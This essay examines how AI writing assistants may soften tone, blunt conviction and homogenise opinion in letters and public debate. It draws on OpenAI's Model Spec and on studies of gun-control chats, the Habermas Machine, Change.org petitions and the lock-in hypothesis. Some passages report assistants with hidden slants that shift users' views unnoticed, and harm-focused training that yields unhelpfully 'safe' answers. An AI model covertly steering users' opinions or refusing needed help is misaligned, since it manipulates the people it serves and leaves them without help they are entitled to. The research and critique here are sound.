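| Translate or reformat this text | No other changes to the text |

For the building limit, OpenAI's example of a bad response is a refusal that lists the drawbacks of low buildings. The company seems to have become more relaxed about persuasion. Its 2024 defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", but the 2025 document permits most persuasion that a user asks for.

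Under the rule most relevant to editing, a model asked to "transform" a text should leave alone everything the user didn't ask it to change. OpenAI illustrates this with code that contains a possible bug. A user in a chat asks the model only to add some labels, so the model adds them, leaves the bug in place and points it out separately. By the same reasoning, a model correcting the grammar of a letter should keep a doubtful claim about traffic and flag it outside the letter.

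"Improve this letter" is a harder request because the user hasn't specified what may change. Either a stronger argument or a more moderate one might count as an improvement. The *Model Spec* advises models to ask or state their assumptions when a request is ambiguous and a wrong guess would be costly. In one example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The recommended response asks what tone she wants and whether she has any memories to include, while the bad one is a flowery card that could be for anybody. A model that follows this advice would ask a resident which side they were on before drafting a letter about Mill Road.

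Under OpenAI's rules, we should therefore expect one-sided text when the user supplies a stance and neutral text when the user doesn't, which roughly fits the UK study and the essay trial. No rule stops a user from putting the model's neutral answer in an essay under their own name. Readers can then take the neutrality that OpenAI intended for the model's own opinions as the user's opinion.

The car essays fit less well, because the students had already taken positions and GPT-5 mini still moved several of the essays towards conditional support. The expert's comments allowed the model to change the argument but not to reverse it, so this looks more like a failure to follow the rules than a result of them.

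Other companies that build writing tools on OpenAI's models can also override the default of neutrality. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about it. An assistant with a hidden slant, like those in the experiments by Jakesch and Williams-Ceci, could therefore be compatible with the *Model Spec*, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose.

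### Comparing versions of the same model

The hypothesis is weakest where it applies findings about a model's own answers to its edits of other people's writing. Bai, Hosking, Zhou and their colleagues studied what models write in response to a question or prompt, or how raters and reward models judge those responses. The same habits could plausibly appear when a model revises a letter, but none of these researchers tested this.

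Preference training also has two goals that can conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a single before-and-after comparison would hide this. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harmlessness, and vice versa. They note that too much emphasis on avoiding harm can produce "safe" answers that don't meet the user's needs. Preference training could therefore produce a bold assistant at one company and a timid one at another, depending on how each mixed the two kinds of preference data.

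A decisive experiment would start with one model that had already learned to follow instructions from examples. Researchers would copy it and give each copy different preference training:

1. human comparisons for helpfulness only;
2. the same comparisons, plus human comparisons for harmlessness;
3. the same helpfulness comparisons, plus rankings by an AI judge that applies a company's rules on neutrality and uncertainty.

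Each copy, and the original model, would then revise the same few hundred letters on local and national disputes. The writers would have rated their own opinions and confidence beforehand. Some requests would ask the model only to polish the letter, and others would ask it to check the claims, since Liao and colleagues found that the type of request makes a large difference. Readers who didn't know which model had revised a letter would rate its anger, assertiveness and stance.

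If training against offence makes people's writing milder, the second copy's letters should be calmer, more hedged and closer to neutral than the first copy's. If they are calmer but just as firm, the hypothesis is right only about tone. If only the third copy's letters are hedged or neutral, that would suggest company rules or AI judges are the cause. If the original model already softened the letters as much as the copies did, the softening would come from the base model or the examples, which both precede the raters' comparisons.

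## Effects on public debate

If assistants change how people sound, they may also change how people argue. Researchers have tested this in live political discussions, first by having AI reword individual messages and later by having it write a statement for a whole group.

### Politer messages about gun control

In an experiment with 1,574 people, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) paired people who wanted stricter US gun laws with people who did not, to discuss the subject in an online chat. In randomly selected conversations, one of the two had an assistant built on GPT-3. Starting with that person's first message of more than four words, and on every other turn after that, the assistant offered three rewordings before the message was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate,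 and one was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

Writers accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time, and the benefits went mainly to their partners. Partners of people who received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, on questions such as whether they had felt understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for their opponents' views in general, and about 6 points higher when the assistant intervened at least four times. The writers didn't rate the conversation more highly, but they also became more respectful of opponents. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect.

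Opinions on gun laws changed no more than in conversations without the assistant. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this as a case of AI improving how citizens communicate without influencing what they believe. But the reworded messages may have misrepresented what people believed, because they contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewordings covered the same topics, such as background checks and school safety, but a message can stay on the topic of background checks while opposing them less firmly. Some partners may have felt understood because their opponent seemed less opposed. Researchers could test this by asking partners to guess the writer's position and comparing the guess with the writer's own answer.

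### A statement for the whole group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used AI to look for agreement. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

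1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and select the best candidates.
3. People ranked the statements they were shown and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which people ranked again.

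The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the others, with some training and the promise of a bonus if the group preferred it. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so an experienced one might have done better.

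This time, opinions did change, and agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous opinions rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read each other's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything special about AI.

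The movement favoured the majority, which grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%. Yet the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched minorities' average share of a group (29%), and the weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. These weights come from embeddings, which measure stance imperfectly, but they suggest that the chance to object protected minorities. People who use ordinary assistants can object too, though the UK writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI paragraphs unedited.

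Critics have since questioned what the agreement means. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that someone can endorse a group statement because it describes a disagreement fairly, without having changed sides.

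A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), raises a problem closer to blunting. In large groups, a system that maximizes endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a claim, everyone in a group of five will accept it 59% of the time, but everyone in a group of fifty will accept it only 0.5% of the time. The Habermas Machine doesn't require unanimity, so the effect would be weaker, but specific claims would still be dropped first.

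### Everyday tools in a group chat

Less carefully designed assistants have helped discussion less. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

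All four tools made comments longer, and the conversation starters led to more equal participation. But no tool improved readers' overall impressions, and all four led to more "dislikes". People who were offered suggested replies chose ones that agreed with the previous comment 49% of the time and ones that disagreed 21% of the time, with agreement rising to 51% when the subject was basic income. A tool that makes agreeing easy could therefore keep people from voicing real disagreements, although people may also hold back from disagreeing with strangers when they write unaided.

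Suspicion that others were using AI may explain some of the poor ratings. In groups with a tool, people thought about 40% of the other members were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without one. Argyle and colleagues' assistant was also designed to make the other person feel heard, whereas these tools mostly helped people say more.

### The case for softer wording

The best argument for softer wording is that opponents are more likely to listen. The gun-control experiment supports this for two-person conversations, at least in the short term. There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that hostility and toxicity on Reddit's largest political forum fell even in comments that a detector judged to be human-written. They suggest that polite AI-assisted comments encouraged other users to be more polite.

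However, toxicity fell by only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average comment scored 0.173. Scores for anger hardly changed, so people seem to have become slightly less rude without becoming less angry. The study covered only the first three months after the release and used an early detector. Civility also improved most clearly among the most active users, who showed the fewest signs of using AI. That is consistent with a spreading norm, but also with some other change on the forum.

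A second argument is that assistants help people who find writing difficult, including those writing in a second language. In the UK study, readers thought people who wrote with AI were better educated, more often took them for native speakers, and trusted them slightly more. It is less clear that people therefore take their views more seriously in public life.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied Change.org, a petition site that gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it gave the tool to Australians. The researchers compared changes in petitions from those three countries with changes in petitions from Australia, so anything that affected all four countries equally would cancel out. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people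 who had the tool.

The typical petition grew by 54 words, from about 110. Independent raters found that petitions from people with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or receive a comment, and the tool did not bring more people to the site. One possible reason is that readers have limited attention, and polish helps a petition stand out only when the others are clumsy.

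*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers. Complaints that a detector flagged as AI-written contained more citations, but judges dismissed them more often. AI may not have hurt these people's chances, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it.

AI assistance could also create new disadvantages. The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine warns that a reward model may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. The group statement would then favour those who are already articulate. And if readers come to associate certain words with AI, people who rely on an assistant for correct English may seem less competent for using those words.

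### The case against

Critics of softer wording reply that anger and conviction are useful information. A council with money for one new crossing needs to know which road frightens people most, and it can't work that out when every letter has the same calm, assured tone.

There is evidence that AI assistance changes how strongly writers seem to feel. In the UK study, AI made writers seem less angry and narrowed the differences in how confident they seemed. On Change.org, the most common verbs in petition titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent once people had the AI tool. "Stop the cars on Mill Road" and "Implement traffic restrictions on Mill Road" ask for much the same thing, but only the first sounds exasperated.

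Letters written without AI are also an unreliable guide to how strongly people feel. Some people write furiously about minor issues, and others are too polite or too unsure of their English to show how worried they are. AI edits that soften the wording remove some of these misleading differences in tone along with the useful ones, and no study has measured which loss is larger.

Another objection is that AI editing makes minority positions less distinct. A resident who wants Mill Road closed for religious processions might end up with a letter about "community wellbeing", which could support almost any plan. In the Change.org data, petitions did become more alike, as their average similarity rose by 0.056 from 0.240, an increase of 23%. This is some of the best evidence of homogenization outside the laboratory, but it comes from a single tool with a single hidden prompt, and the embeddings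 can't show whether petitions lost unusual demands or only unusual wording. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), a small study of replies to online hate, reports that some of its ten participants found that highly empathetic suggestions clashed with their own voice.

Officials who use AI to read what the public sends them may also miss minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarize them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views. If an assistant has already made a resident's unusual argument sound ordinary, a summarizer is probably even more likely to miss it.

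There is no direct evidence for critics' further fear that officials will underestimate how strongly people feel. The summarizing study tested what models leave out, not how officials respond to softened letters. Officials could even overestimate how strongly people feel, since readers in the UK study thought people who wrote with AI held more extreme opinions than they actually held. A useful test would give council staff letters written with and without AI, ask them to estimate how much each resident cares, and compare their estimates with what the residents say.

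### How a feedback loop could narrow debate

So far, these arguments concern a single round of writing and reading. The feedback argument says that the effects could build up over time:

1. Assistants write or revise much of the text that people publish, so their habits spread through it.
2. Readers pick up some of those habits and use them even when they write or speak without help.
3. Companies train new models on this text, and on ratings from people who have become used to it.
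4. The new models favour the same habits more strongly, and the range of wording or opinion shrinks further.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, provide good evidence for the second step. They studied 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled unscripted, so the speakers were unlikely to be reading AI text aloud. They compared each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often with other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

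In science and technology podcasts, use of the word "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, and 13 of those increases were statistically significant.

Podcasts can't show that using a chatbot caused the change in any one speaker, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

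This shows that people pick up words from a chatbot without realizing it. It doesn't show that they pick up opinions in the same way, or that speech becomes less varied overall, since a new word can add to someone's vocabulary. The habit can also fade. By the end of the study, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below its expected level. The researchers think people began to avoid the word once it became known as an AI word, and newer GPT models also use it less.

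### Lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the feedback loop between people and AI. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own observations and report their beliefs to the AI, which combines those beliefs and reports the result back to them.

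A chatbot that learns from its users can lead them to count their own opinions twice. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that Mill Road is dangerous, and the chatbot later tells her that people consider Mill Road dangerous. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on her own opinion. She becomes more certain, and the chatbot then learns from her greater certainty.

Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's reported belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will settle on a false answer if

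(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both values at 0.2, the left side is 4, so false beliefs lock in. With both values at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

The condition looks easy to meet in a large population only because the AI treats every user as a separate source of evidence. If it divided its trust among them, so that λ₁ was 1/(*N* − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also shows only that the final answer will be wrong, and the error could be very small.

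The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small GPT model. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the agents' opinions converged. Some agents adopted more hedged views along the way, but the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A loop could therefore make opinions both more alike and more extreme. But the agents were copies of one model, following instructions about how much to trust the authority, so they may behave very differently from people.

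Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from a site that gave free access to GPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people typed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety moved downwards after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

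The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. An update might have changed which tasks people brought to the site. A narrower range of requests to a chatbot is also very different from a narrower range of beliefs.

Whether a loop keeps narrowing opinion depends on how much variety people add from outside it. Suppose opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and each generation of models moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards the average. After five generations, the standard deviation would be about 15. But if events and personal experience added independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 in each generation, the standard deviation would level off at about 23.

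### When small shifts add up

A shift too small to notice in one letter can matter when millions of people share an assistant. Suppose a national consultation on banning cars from shopping streets receives a million letters, and the writers' support for a ban follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Half the letters would then lean towards a ban and half against it. If the assistant adds two points of support to every letter, about 32,000 letters will change sides, and about 53% will lean towards a ban.

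Whether the average really moves depends on who uses what, and how they react:

| Situation | Change in average support |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses an assistant that adds 2 points | +2 |
| A quarter of people use it, and the rest write unaided | +0.5 |
| Half use it, and half use one that subtracts 2 points | 0 |
| Everyone is offered it, but a third resist and end up 4 points lower | 0 |

The third row assumes that assistants lean in different directions, so their slants partly cancel out. If several equally popular assistants had independent slants of about two points each, the typical overall slant would be two divided by the square root of their number, or one point for four assistants. But Wenger and Kenett found that different companies' models give unusually similar answers, and in the UK study three companies' models changed readers' impressions in much the same way. Having more assistants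 to choose from doesn't cancel out a slant they share.

The last row assumes an unusually strong reaction. Some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did write rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, and speakers seem to have turned against "delve" once they recognized it. But people can push back only against influence they notice, and most users of slanted assistants didn't notice the slant.

The average opinion may also stay the same because opponents and supporters of the ban have moved equally far in opposite directions. Officials who looked only at the average would then conclude that AI had made no difference, even though the public would seem more divided to anyone who read the letters.
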